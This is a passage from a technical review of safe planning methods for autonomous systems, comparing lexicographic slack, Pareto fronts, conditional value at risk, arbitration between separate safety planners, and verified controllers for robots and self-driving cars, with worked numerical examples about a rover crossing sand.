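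This guarantee can make the planner too strict. With γ = 0.9 and a total slack of 0.002, the allowance is only 0.0002 per step. The detour's probability of losing the rover is 0.001 higher than that of stopping, so the planner discards the detour and stops, even if this is the only hazard on the drive. The designer would have to raise the total slack to 0.01 to make the detour available. Giving the full 0.002 to each step would also allow the detour, but over 20 such decisions the extra risk could reach about 0.04.

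Miura and colleagues call this method *local action restriction* and cite an earlier result that its policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best. Their own algorithm applies the slack to the total expected cost from the starting state. It finds the best value of the most important objective, adds the slack to set a limit, and then optimizes the next objective within that limit. They compared the two methods on a simulated rescue that ranked time above fuel, a racing car, and route planning for a hybrid vehicle.

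In the rescue problem, the local method's results jumped as the slack changed, while the optimal method found compromises in between. In the racing problem, the local method's values also fluctuated more than the optimal method's, but both methods reached similar values on each objective. The tests show that local slack is hard to tune, but not that it usually leads to bad policies.

The optimal method can be slow if it considers every state. On an open racetrack, linear programming over all 74,636 states took 362 seconds, while heuristic search generated 3,766 states and took 23 seconds. On another track, heuristic search took 379 seconds and linear programming took 58, because the search started with uninformative estimates. When Miura and colleagues supplied better estimates by first solving the main objective, the search time fell to 45 seconds.

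*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) still uses local slack, keeping every action in each state that is within a small tolerance of the best. Its most important objective is the largest single cost on the route instead of the sum. This suits harms such as peak impact force, where ten light knocks do not amount to one heavy blow. The state must therefore record the largest cost so far, even while the planner is optimising the other objectives.

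For hazards such as the hidden crust, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extended slack to POMDPs.

### Putting the task first

A lexicographic order can also rank the task above the harm, as *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) does for negative side effects. The slack is then the amount of task value the agent may give up to avoid them. In the rover table, the rover slows down with a slack of 10, takes the partial detour with 25 and takes the full detour with 30.

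The agent starts with no information about side effects and learns a penalty for them from human feedback or by exploring. In the test, it crosses a grid with puddles, where a fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if it splashes a pedestrian. The agent learned on one 15 × 15 grid and caused far fewer side effects across five test grids.

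Some of the feedback indicated only whether an action was acceptable, and the agent gave every unacceptable action the same penalty. The penalty therefore did not reflect the difference in severity between splashing a pedestrian and splashing an empty pavement. A more lenient form of feedback marked only the severe cases as unacceptable.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also calculate how much slack the agent needs to avoid side effects completely. The planner solves the task, forbids every action that causes a side effect, solves it again and takes the difference in value. For example, if three puddles lie on the only route, slowing down for them adds a total of 3 to the cost, so the agent needs a slack of 3. If no solution remains, the planner returns infinity. This would happen for the rover if any chance of loss counted as a side effect, since even stopping carries some risk.

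This order limits the interference but not the harm. With a slack of 10, the rover would accept a 0.010 chance of loss, however much it was worth. A later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), therefore restricts the approach to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Its main example is a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box. The owner might prefer some dirt on the rug if going around it took ten times as long.

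They preferred ranking the objectives to weighting them because the time to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units, and because weights need tuning and may give no guarantee about the task. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues later applied the same approach to groups of agents whose tasks are independent but whose side effects depend on one another.

### Letting a person choose

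A designer can compute the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto-optimal choices, and show it to a person instead of choosing a weight, a limit or an order in advance. To compute it, the planner removes every action for which another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. All five rover actions remain, including the partial detour. If random mixtures are available, the partial detour is removed because a mixture offers the same safety with only 15 units of interference.

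In a larger MDP, the planner can trace the front by solving the constrained problem with different limits. Varying C in the weighted sum is simpler but misses choices like the partial detour.

Along the front, each reduction of 0.001 in the probability of loss adds 1 unit of interference when the rover moves from continuing to slowing down, 2.5 units from slowing down to the detour, and 30 units from the detour to stopping. A person can see the sharp increase at the last step and choose the detour without deciding how much the rover is worth.

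Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that a person choosing between several plans may also notice and avoid a side effect that the model cannot represent. For example, a rover driver might recognise the rocks along the detour as the kind that tear wheels. Klassen et al. add that choosing a plan can take more human effort than is available.

The number of plans also grows quickly. Ten crossings with four actions each give more than a million combinations, and Miura and colleagues warn that a very large set of policies may be hard to present. A rover that meets unexpected sand between messages from Earth cannot wait for someone to consult a chart. Its operators would have to choose a policy from the front before the drive, or give the rover a rule for picking one, such as accepting further precautions until the interference they add is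 grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Rare and severe harm

A 10% chance of losing 100 units and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 10, so a weighted sum gives them the same score even though the second carries a small chance of disaster. *Conditional value at risk* distinguishes them by averaging only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the average loss is 100 units in the first case and 200 in the second.

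If Z is the total cost of a run and q is the share of outcomes to average over, the measure is

CVaR = minimum over z of [ z + E[max(0, Z − z)] / q ]

The best z is the cost at which the worst share of outcomes begins. For the rover, let Z be the interference, plus 1,000 if the rover is lost. When the rover continues, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% in which it is lost and 3% in which nothing happens, so their average Z is (2 × 1,000 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 400. The table gives the other values.

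| Action | All outcomes | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 20 | 210 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Detour | 32 | 70 | 230 | 1,030 |
| Stop | 61 | 80 | 160 | 1,060 |

The planner chooses the detour when it considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, stops at 1%, and continues at 0.1%. The rover is lost in all of the worst 0.1% of outcomes, whichever action it takes, so the measure no longer reflects that some actions make the loss less likely. The actions then differ only in interference, and continuing has none. A designer who uses a smaller share of the worst outcomes to be more cautious can therefore end up with the most dangerous action.

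When there is only one kind of harm, the measure adds little to a weighted sum. As long as every probability of loss is below q, it gives the same totals as a weighted sum with the penalty for a loss divided by q, so the figures for the worst 5% match those for C = 20,000. It is more useful when an action can lead to harms of very different severity, as in the example of losing 100 or 10,000 units.

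This measure is also harder to compute because the worst share depends on the cost of the whole run, so the state must include the cost so far. The planner can then fix a value of z, solve the resulting MDP, and repeat with other values until it finds the best. A plan that is best at the start may no longer look best halfway through, because the worst outcomes from that point are different. Estimating the measure also takes a lot of data. Engineers need about 100,000 simulated runs to see 100 examples of the worst 0.1%.

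### Should harm have a price?

One argument for a fixed price is that the alternatives also imply prices. Under the limit of 0.005, the rover randomises between slowing down and the detour. Relaxing the limit by 0.001 would save 2.5 units, which implies a price of 2,500 for the rover. Tightening the limit to below 0.002 would raise the implied price to 30,000, because the planner would have to start using the stop. A designer who sets a limit without calculating the implied price may be surprised by it.

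Using a single weight for loss relative to interference also prevents waste. Suppose separate rules for two hazards make the rover stop at one and continue through the other. The total interference is 60 and the probability of loss is about 0.021. Taking the detour at one and slowing down at the other would reduce the interference to 40 and the probability of loss to about 0.012. No single weight leads to the first pair of choices, because stopping requires a weight of at least 30,000 and continuing requires one of at most 1,000.

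Expected utility theory gives the argument a formal basis. Shakerinava and colleagues restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that a single number can represent any preferences that satisfy four axioms. Besides independence, the axioms require that a person can compare any two options, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that preferences satisfy *continuity*. Continuity means that, for the same three options, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the rover, a small enough chance of loss would then be worth taking for a better scientific result.

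Under strict priority, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. Shakerinava and colleagues make this an axiom, "Safety First", which replaces continuity where the unsafe outcome is concerned. They prove that a planner with such preferences must first compare options by their probability of safety and use the expected utility of the safe outcomes only to break ties. Because these preferences still satisfy the independence axiom, the planner's best policy need not randomise and is the same from every starting state, unlike the best policy of a constrained MDP.

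Priority also has a practical advantage, because it protects against errors in the value of the task. If someone enters the task values on a scale ten times too large, the interference of the four actions becomes 0, 100, 300 and 600. With C still at 5,000, the totals are 100, 150, 310 and 605, so minimizing the total makes the rover continue through the sand instead of making the detour. A strict order still selects the stop, and both the slack of 0.002 and the limit of 0.005 still select the detour if the choice is fixed.

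A rule that gives safety strict priority ignores the value of the task, so it cannot allow more risk even when the task is worth ten times as much. A rover about to lose its only chance to study a site might reasonably take more risk. Strict priority also works badly when no action is completely safe. If stopping at every hazard reduced the rover's risk even slightly, the rule would make it stop each time, and it would do very little science. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

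They also accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In the rover table, setting the penalty for a loss anywhere above 30,000 leads to the same choice as strict priority. But that threshold depends on the actions in the table. If another action had an interference of 120 and a loss probability of 0.0009, the penalty would have to exceed 600,000 before the planner chose that action over stopping. A designer who wants safety to come first would have to recalculate the penalty for each new environment, but could keep the same priority order.

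Weights that trade harm against task delay are easiest to defend when the people who set them also bear the loss. A space agency can decide what its own rover is worth. But when a delivery robot might injure a pedestrian, the operator gains from faster deliveries while the pedestrian bears the risk. A regulator can keep the operator's profits out of the calculation by limiting the probability of injury, but still has to decide how much delay a given reduction in injuries is worth.

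## Separate safety planners with an arbiter

Every rule for combining severity and interference needs a value of each for every available action. One planner can calculate all these values if its model covers the task and every hazard. Alternatively, a designer can use one planner for the task, one for sand and one for storms, then add an arbiter that picks one action from their outputs.

The 2022 design by Svegliato, Basich and colleagues divides the work among a task process, a safety process for each concern and a conflict resolver. They call it *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning, because part of the software supervises the planners instead of planning the task. They tested it on a simulated rover, which can show that the parts work together but not how they cope with terrain the simulator's developers did not anticipate.

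### From several recommendations to one action

A safety process for sand can have a much smaller model than a planner for the whole mission. Its state might record wheel slip, sinkage and slope, but not which science sites the rover has yet to visit. The designer must also decide whether the process sends the conflict resolver only its preferred action or a score for every action.

Suppose the rover is at the edge of the sand, with a dust storm approaching and shelter on the far side. The sand process uses the loss probabilities from the rover table. The storm process estimates the probability of losing the rover to the storm, which rises with the time the rover takes to reach shelter. The task process calculates how much each intervention would interfere with the task.

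| Action | Interference | Loss to sand | Loss to storm | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Slow down | 10 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Detour | 30 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Stop | 60 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

The last column adds the two probabilities. This overstates the total very slightly, because the rover can be lost only once.

The sand process recommends stopping and the storm process recommends continuing. If each sends only its preferred action, the resolver has two options and no way to compare them. A fixed ranking that put sand above storms would make the rover stop, which is the most dangerous of the four actions. Slowing down is the safest action, but neither process recommended it.

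The resolver can find this compromise if it has a score for every action. A lexicographic order that puts the combined probability first selects slowing down. A weighted sum does too if the rover is worth more than about 1,430 units, and below that value it selects continuing. The detour and the stop are never selected, whatever the rover's value, because slowing down is safer than either and interferes less. When sand was the only hazard, all four actions were Pareto-optimal.

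The scores have to be on the same scale. If the storm process overstated its probabilities fourfold, the combined figures would be 0.024 for continuing and 0.026 for slowing down, and a resolver that put safety first would send the rover across at full speed. Exaggerated estimates give a process more influence over the outcome, so engineers need to check the processes against each other as well as individually.

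The resolver must also count interference only once. If both safety processes reported the 10-unit task penalty for slowing down and the resolver added the two reports, the rover value at which slowing down becomes worthwhile would double to about 2,860 units. A rover valued at 2,000 units would then continue when it should slow down.

A resolver could instead rank actions by their worst single concern, without adding concerns together. Here it would also choose to slow down. But it would choose an action with ten 0.009 chances of loss over one with a single 0.010 chance, even though the ten, if independent, give about a 0.086 chance of at least one loss. This rule is therefore a poor choice for a system with many safety processes.

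### One exception handler at a time

Svegliato and colleagues' 2019 system for self-driving cars avoids conflicting recommendations by letting only one process act at a time. The system keeps a *belief*, a probability for normal operation and for each type of exception. While the belief favours normal operation, a regular process drives the car along its route for a fixed period. When the belief points to an exception, the system suspends the regular process and runs a handler for that exception to completion. Each process returns a signal, for example that an obstacle is still blocking the road, which the system uses to update the belief.

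The top level is a POMDP in which running a whole process counts as one action. It represents each process by four summaries, called profiles, rather than by its internal steps. Three of them give, for each starting state, the probability of each ordinary state afterwards, the probability of each exception afterwards, and the expected cost. The fourth gives the probability of each signal, given the state in which the process ends. An engineer can therefore replace a handler's internal model without changing the top level, provided the profiles are still accurate.

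The car's regular process plans a route between intersections and assumes that the road is clear. One handler deals with static obstacles such as a parked car, another with dynamic obstacles such as a garbage truck that stops and starts, and a third with erratic obstacles such as an animal. They share a model whose 40 states combine five positions of the car relative to the obstacle, whether each of two lanes is open, and whether the obstacle is blocking the way. The probability that the obstacle moves differs between handlers, so the static handler passes at once, the dynamic handler passes with caution, and the erratic handler waits. If an obstacle doesn't have its own handler, the car hands control to the driver, at a high penalty.

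The car can also wait or edge forward to learn more. Suppose it has met an obstacle that it believes is static with probability 0.5, dynamic with 0.3 and erratic with 0.2. (These probabilities and the costs that follow are invented.) The chance of observing no movement is 0.9 for a static obstacle, 0.5 for a dynamic one and 0.3 for an erratic one. After one observation without movement, the probability that the obstacle is static is

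0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.68

Suppose the static handler takes 12 seconds if the obstacle is static and 100 if it is not, and asking the driver always takes 30. The static handler is then the better choice only if the probability that the obstacle is static is above about 0.80. At 0.68, the car should ask the driver or look again. A second observation without movement raises the probability to 0.81, which is high enough to use the static handler. If the car asks the driver whenever it observes movement, the second look saves about 1.2 seconds on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than that.

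Svegliato and colleagues tested the system on a route with twelve obstacles, three of each type and three that the car could not recognise. They counted a collision or an endless wait as an incident.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Handovers to the driver | Time driven autonomously | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 |
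| Driver and static | 0 | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 |
| Driver, static and dynamic | 0 | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 |
| Driver and all three | 0 | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 |

Asking the driver already prevented every incident, so the automated handlers reduced interference but not harm. Each new handler saved about 50 seconds over three obstacles, or nearly 17 seconds per obstacle. According to the paper, a safe transfer of control takes 8.0 seconds. If handing control to the driver and taking it back each take that long, handovers account for 16 of the 17 seconds saved, and the handlers were hardly any faster than the driver at getting past the obstacle itself.

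The car without handlers is a weak comparison, because its planner assumed an empty road and failed at every obstacle. A car that stopped and waited for a gap would have been a more informative comparison. The researchers also ran the full system on a prototype on a real road, where it dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. This test shows that the system can run on a real vehicle, but it included too few obstacles to estimate how often the system would cause harm.

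Their paper also sketches a proof that the car can handle every obstacle it detects and identifies. The proof relies on the car being able to stop, which avoids a collision, and then wait until the obstacle no longer blocks the road. If the obstacle is a parked car, the handler's model must give it some chance of moving, although the paper defines a static obstacle as one that remains stopped permanently. The guarantee does not cover obstacles that the car misidentifies, such as a delivery van that looks parked but pulls out as the car begins to pass.

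Running one handler at a time causes trouble when two exceptions occur together. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The system's list of exceptions contains a static obstacle and an erratic obstacle, but no combination of the two. If the belief gives each a probability of 0.5, the system treats the scene as containing one or the other, not both. The static handler would pass at once, which is right for the parked car but dangerous for the pedestrian.

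A designer could add combinations to the list, but three types of obstacle have seven combinations, counting each type on its own, and ten types have 1,023. The 2022 design runs its safety processes in parallel. It needs a conflict resolver, which the earlier system did not, because one process can recommend passing while another recommends stopping.

### Smaller models and easier additions

The main argument for separate models is the size of a joint one. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that a single POMDP covering navigation and n types of obstacle would have 40ⁿ states for each intersection. With 30 intersections and three types, that is 30 × 40³ = 1,920,000 states, which they say even state-of-the-art solvers could not handle. The separate models have 30 + 3 × 40 = 150 states in total, and the top level adds 4 × 4 = 16, for four waiting times and four possibilities for the obstacle.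 A fourth type of obstacle would make the joint model 40 times as large, with about 77 million states, but would add only 40 states to the low-level models and 4 to the top level.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the separate design, because most of the saving comes from ignoring combinations of obstacles. The joint model represents every combination of the three obstacles' states, while the separate system assumes one exception at a time. A joint model with the same assumption would need only 30 × (1 + 3 × 40) = 3,630 states, far fewer than two million. That is still about 22 times as many as the separate system has, and partial observability would make the joint model harder to solve than an MDP of the same size.

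For a rover team, the more useful benefit may be that engineers can add a safety process without changing the existing models. If they discover mid-mission that fine dust jams a joint, they can write and test a dust process separately. If the rover later stops unexpectedly, they can check its log to see which process recommended the stop.

They still have to check how the new process interacts with the others. Ten safety processes form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Each process can also raise false alarms. If ten processes each call for an unnecessary stop in 1% of hours, and their errors are independent, at least one does so in nearly 10% of hours. Whether the rover stops depends on the resolver, but if the resolver stopped it for every alarm, the rover would lose a lot of driving time even though each process looked reliable in testing.

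Separate processes also do not help with a hazard that nobody has identified. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021), summarised in UMass Amherst's *Research*, describes a way to try to predict failures without a list of them. Before deployment, the robot learns to recognise when its perception is likely to be wrong, without tying those errors to particular places. During deployment, it learns how such errors lead to task failures and plans paths that avoid them. In simulation, this approach did better than a baseline that relied on failure frequencies, and the researchers also tested it on a real robot.

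Such a predictor could serve as another safety process, covering places where the robot is likely to fail for reasons no other process models. But it learns only about failures that begin with perception errors, so a rover with a perfect view of a crust that only looks firm would get no warning. A predicted failure also has no obvious severity, so the resolver would need information about whether failing means arriving late or losing the rover.

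### Joint effects that separate planners miss

In the storm illustration, the resolver could safely add the scores because each action determined the whole crossing. Most actions leave later choices open. A safety process that plans alone scores an action as if it will make those later choices itself, so two processes' scores may be based on different later choices.

Suppose the rover can retreat to firm ground now or wait an hour for better light. If it waits, it must then take the detour or cross the sand. The probabilities below are again invented.

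| Plan | Loss to sand | Loss to storm | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat now | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Wait, then detour | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Wait, then cross | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

The sand process gives waiting a score of 0.002, because it plans to take the detour afterwards. The storm process gives waiting a score of 0.003, because it plans to cross. The resolver adds these to get 0.005, compares that with 0.010 for retreating, and chooses waiting. But the rover cannot both take the detour and cross. The lowest risk it can achieve after waiting is 0.023, more than twice the risk of retreating.

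The mistake can only make an action look safer than it is. If Vᵢ(s, π) is the expected harm from concern i when the rover starts in state s and follows policy π, then

min over π of Σᵢ Vᵢ(s, π) ≥ Σᵢ min over π of Vᵢ(s, π)

The left side is the least total harm that any single policy can achieve. The right side adds up the least harm for each concern, even if each minimum needs a different policy. The two are equal only when one policy is best for every concern. So the resolver may underestimate the total harm even if every process has a perfect model of its own hazard and the harms are additive. The error tends to favour actions that postpone a decision, such as waiting, because they leave the most room for the processes to plan different futures.

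One remedy is for every process to score the policy that the rover will actually follow. If both processes assume that the rover crosses after waiting, their scores are 0.020 and 0.003, and the resolver correctly retreats. But this requires predicting the resolver's later choices. Whether it picks the detour or the crossing depends on the storm, so the sand and storm processes each need some information about the other's hazard. Adding that information makes the models larger and closer to the joint model that the designer wanted to avoid.

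Precautions can also interfere with each other physically. A dust process might close the cover on the rover's cameras, while the sand process might slow the rover so that the cameras have time to examine the ground. The recommendations concern different parts of the rover, so a resolver could accept both without detecting a conflict. The rover would then cross the sand slowly with its cameras covered. Similarly, a full battery can power a detour that uses 30% of its charge, a wait that uses 50% or overnight heating that uses 40%, but not all three, which together need 120%.

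Shared resources are easier to fix. The resolver can keep one battery budget and reject any set of precautions that exceeds it, without a joint model of the hazards. The camera cover problem is harder because someone has to realise that the sand process depends on the cameras and record that dependence. A short simulation of the combined actions before the rover carries them out could catch some of these conflicts, if the simulator includes the dependence.

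The resolver may also switch back and forth. Suppose the rover starts the detour and the storm comes closer. Based on the storm process's scores, the resolver turns the rover back towards the sand. The slip increases there, the sand process's scores worsen, and the rover turns round again. Each choice looks reasonable on the latest scores, but the rover makes little progress and spends longer exposed to both hazards. The 2019 system avoids this by running each handler until it finishes, but it may respond late to a second exception. A compromise is to switch only when the new action is better by a set margin, or when the current one crosses a danger limit.

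Svegliato and colleagues leave simultaneous, interacting exceptions to future work. The parallel safety processes from 2022 can respond to several concerns at once, but running in parallel does not by itself give any process a model of the others.

### Arbitrating between complete driving plans

The Safety Shell, an architecture for automated driving, also has an arbiter, but it chooses between parallel driving channels rather than between planners that each specialize in one hazard. Each channel proposes how the whole car should move. For a pedestrian beside a parked car, one channel might propose stopping and another moving slowly into the next lane. Each proposal has to deal with both obstacles, so the arbiter does not have to combine a plan for the parked car with a plan for the pedestrian.

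This makes it easier to keep a plan consistent but requires more work in each channel. A safety process for sand can ignore storms, but a driving channel that ignored pedestrians would be of little use on a city street. Engineers who discover a new hazard may therefore have to revise several channels, whereas a rover team with separate safety processes could add a new process. The arbiter also cannot combine the best parts of two plans unless some channel proposes the combination.

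Parallel channels protect against each other's errors only if they fail in different situations. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If half of each channel's misses come from glare that blinds both at once, both miss about 0.5%, fifty times as many. Two channels with different sensors are therefore likely to be more useful than two copies of the better channel.

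When the channels disagree, the arbiter needs a rule for choosing between them. The cautious rule is to brake if either channel detects a pedestrian. This reduces missed pedestrians but increases needless braking. If each channel has false alarms on 2% of clear stretches of road, and these are independent, the car brakes needlessly on nearly 4%. Requiring both channels to agree would cut this to 0.04%, but if misses are also independent, the car would fail to brake for nearly 2% of pedestrians, about twice as many as with one channel alone.

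## Planning interventions inside one model

Separate planners may base their scores on different later choices, which can mislead an arbiter. A single model that contains the task, hazards, precautions and return to work avoids this problem. In the earlier choice between retreating and waiting for better light, a joint planner would score each complete plan against both hazards and choose to retreat. But the joint model is larger, and designers keep it solvable partly by leaving things out.

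### From a hazard list to a Markov decision process

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) models a work cell at a British company, where an operator passes metal parts across a workbench to a robot arm, which takes them to a spot welder. The company's existing sensors trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or reaches across the bench while the machines are running. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) extends the model and tests the resulting controller in simulation.

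The method starts with a list of hazards, each with a precaution and a condition for going back to work.

| Hazard | Precaution | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench together | Robot stops but stays powered | Operator has left the bench |
| Operator reaches into the bench while the robot is away | Robot limits its force if it brings a part | Operator has left the bench |
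| Operator enters the guarded area while machines run | Welder off, robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance, warning to leave | Operator has left the area |
| Operator stands close to the active welder | Welder off, robot stops but stays powered | Operator has left and the cell is reset |

The list also includes three accidents: a hard collision with the arm, a lighter contact, and burns from welding sparks.

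Each entry becomes a *risk factor*, a small model whose main phases are inactive, active, mitigated and mishap. A *risk structure* combines the factors and records which can occur together. When the operator walks up to the active welder, the range finder's reading moves that hazard from inactive to active. The controller changes the robot's safety mode, then its activity, and then tells the operator to leave. The hazard counts as mitigated only once the operator has left. The controller then cancels the warning, relaxes the safety mode and restarts the work. If it restarted while the operator was still there, it would have to stop again immediately and could repeat this indefinitely.

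Ranking safety modes by risk settles conflicts between hazards. If the arm has already stopped for one hazard and the precaution for a second is only to slow down, the arm stays stopped, because moving again, even slowly, ranks as riskier. Before resuming work, the controller checks every hazard that is still active or mitigated and allows only what is permitted under all of them. With separate safety processes, a conflict resolver would have to make both decisions.

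The YAP tool translates the risk structure into code for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models and finds optimal policies for them. Each line of code gives an action, the condition that makes it available, and the probabilities of its outcomes. The code records the operator's true position separately from the range finder's reading, and the controller detects hazards from the reading. An MDP can therefore represent a faulty sensor, but its policy, unlike a POMDP policy, does not maintain a probability distribution over the operator's possible positions.

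Without data from the factory, Gleirscher and Calinescu had to guess the probabilities. They assumed a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell despite knowing that the machines are running, and a 5% chance that the range finder misses the entry. If the hazard goes undetected or the controller reacts too late, the chance of an accident is 20%. If the controller always reacts in time, each opportunity to enter the cell leads to an accident with probability 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. With no controller, the probability would be 0.02. If the range finder missed 10% of entries, the probability with the controller would double to 0.002.

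### Scoring the precautions

The designer can give each hazard several precautions and several ways to resume. For instance, after the operator has left the welder, the robot can finish the weld or exchange the part and start again. Gleirscher and colleagues estimated by hand how much each precaution disrupts production, how much it annoys the operator and how much effort it takes, including wear and energy. The table shows their example scores for the welder hazard, with the alarm at an intensity of 1.

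| Precaution | Disruption | Nuisance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, visual warning | 9 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Powered stop, visual warning | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Emergency stop, sound and visual warning | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Each precaution is best on one score, so all three are Pareto-optimal. But the planner in the later study adds disruption and effort, which gives totals of 14.5, 14 and 15. The sound alarm then has the worst total as well as the highest nuisance, and the model gives it no offsetting benefit, because both emergency stops put the cell in the same state and send the operator the same message. The model omits the possibility that people notice a loud alarm sooner.

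The ordinary actions of the process produce both productivity and risk. The productivity of a robot movement depends on the safety mode, and the movement adds to the risk score only while a hazard is active. For example, moving the arm to the table while the operator is near the welder and guiding the arm by hand adds 0.4 × 5 × 9 = 18 units of risk. These units rank actions and modes by danger and are not probabilities of an accident.

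### The query and the chosen policy

One of the queries that Gleirscher and Calinescu list for PRISM is a constrained MDP:

maximise E[productivity], subject to E[severity] ≤ s and E[risk] ≤ r

PRISM can also check statements about the result, such as whether the cell can still finish its production cycle after a hazard. A controller that stopped the welder and never restarted it might prevent accidents but would fail this check.

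In the part of one policy that they traced, the operator approaches the welder, and the range finder misses this with probability 0.05, leaving the hazard unhandled. Otherwise, the machines complete one more work step, the controller stops them, the operator leaves, and the cell finishes its cycle.

PRISM's policy makes every open choice in the model, including the operator's. A query that maximises productivity can therefore select convenient operator behaviour as well as good controller decisions. In a model with two hazards, the most productive policy escaped from hazardous states without an accident 88% of the time on average, and never from the worst state. A policy optimised on the controller's own scores averaged 98%, with 95% from the worst state. Gleirscher and Calinescu attribute the difference to competition between the production and controller rewards. Because PRISM limits the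 minimising of totals, they also maximised nuisance and treated a higher score as better.

The 2022 version corrects both problems. The controller and the other actors take turns, and the operator chooses among the available actions with equal probability. A search program called EvoChecker then tries different settings for the controller and keeps those that are Pareto-optimal on relative productivity, nuisance and risk. Real operators do not choose uniformly, and Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that assuming they do may bias the optimisation.

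### What the verified controller achieved

In a model with three hazards, the controller raised the average probability of avoiding an accident from 87% to 97%, which cut the average accident probability by 77%. In the worst state, the probability of avoiding an accident was 63% with or without the controller. The averages give every hazardous state equal weight, however rarely the cell enters it, so they cannot be used to predict the number of accidents per shift.

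Gleirscher and colleagues also compared combinations of precautions over 50 steps. The choice of precaution for the welder hazard did not affect either score, so the table omits it.

| Both at the workbench | Operator in the guarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Limit force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Stop | Adapt speed to distance | 48.15 | 59 |
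| Limit force | Limit force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

Always stopping costs 42% of the productivity that the cell would have without a controller. The most productive controller costs 20% and removes 77% of the risk. (The paper gives the loss as 25%, which is how much more productive the cell is without that controller.)

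The second row looks like the best compromise for a wide range of weights on risk. Limiting the arm's force at the workbench instead of stopping the arm adds 7.69 units of productivity and 9 units of risk. Moving from the second row to the sixth adds another 6.67 units of productivity but 59 more units of risk. A weighted sum therefore selects the second row if a unit of risk is worth between about 0.11 and 0.85 units of productivity. The fourth row is never worth choosing, because the fifth is both safer and more productive.

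The next test used a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because the pandemic restricted access to the laboratory replica. In 100 runs, a simulated operator reached across the workbench and then walked to the welder, pausing for different lengths of time. The controller detected and mitigated the hazards every time, and the work resumed. The researchers then added a second operator, who walked up to the active welder while the first reached across the bench. The controller neither switched off the welder nor warned the second operator.

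The risk structure had ruled out this situation because it included the constraint that the workbench and welder hazards could not occur together, which is true when only one person works in the cell. PRISM's proofs hold only if such constraints do. Gleirscher and colleagues added the second operator deliberately to test this limit and regard the case as outside the process they modelled, although a visitor to the factory would not know that the model excludes a second person.

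### Rare accidents in a tree search

PRISM calculates probabilities from the model, so its results include even a one-in-a-million event. Many planners for large problems instead simulate possible futures, and may never simulate one in which the accident happens.

Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016), in *Safe Multi-objective Planning with a Posteriori Preferences*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search to a POMDP with several objectives. The planner builds a tree of actions and observations by repeatedly following a promising branch, adding an untried action, simulating what happens next, and using the result to update the scores along the branch. Each score is a list of costs, and the planner keeps a Pareto front of the best plans found so far.

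Their planner considers safety and performance in one search but calculates them from different models. A process model describes the task, while smaller risk models estimate the probability of each hazardous state. A mode model determines which risk models currently apply. Before simulating an action, the planner updates the relevant risk models and removes the action if its risk is unacceptable. It then treats the risk of the remaining actions as one of its objectives, so it can still prefer the safer of two acceptable plans.

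Eastwood and colleagues considered merging everything into one process model but decided against it. They argue that a merged model would hide important details about safety and that the planner could update it only approximately. Separate risk models are small enough to update exactly, but they must be consistent with the process model. The researchers leave how to build valid risk models to future work.

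The example is a robot on a 4 × 4 grid whose bottom row has cliff squares between the start and the goal. On some squares above the cliff, the robot may slip down one square as it moves. The planner ran 100,000 simulations in each of three tests.

| Chance of slipping | Risk model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Reaches the goal safely, with extra steps planned in case of slips |
| 0.000001 | No | Up, right, right, right, down, along the edge of the cliff |
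| 0.000001 | Yes | Up, up, right, right, right, down, down, one square away from the edge |

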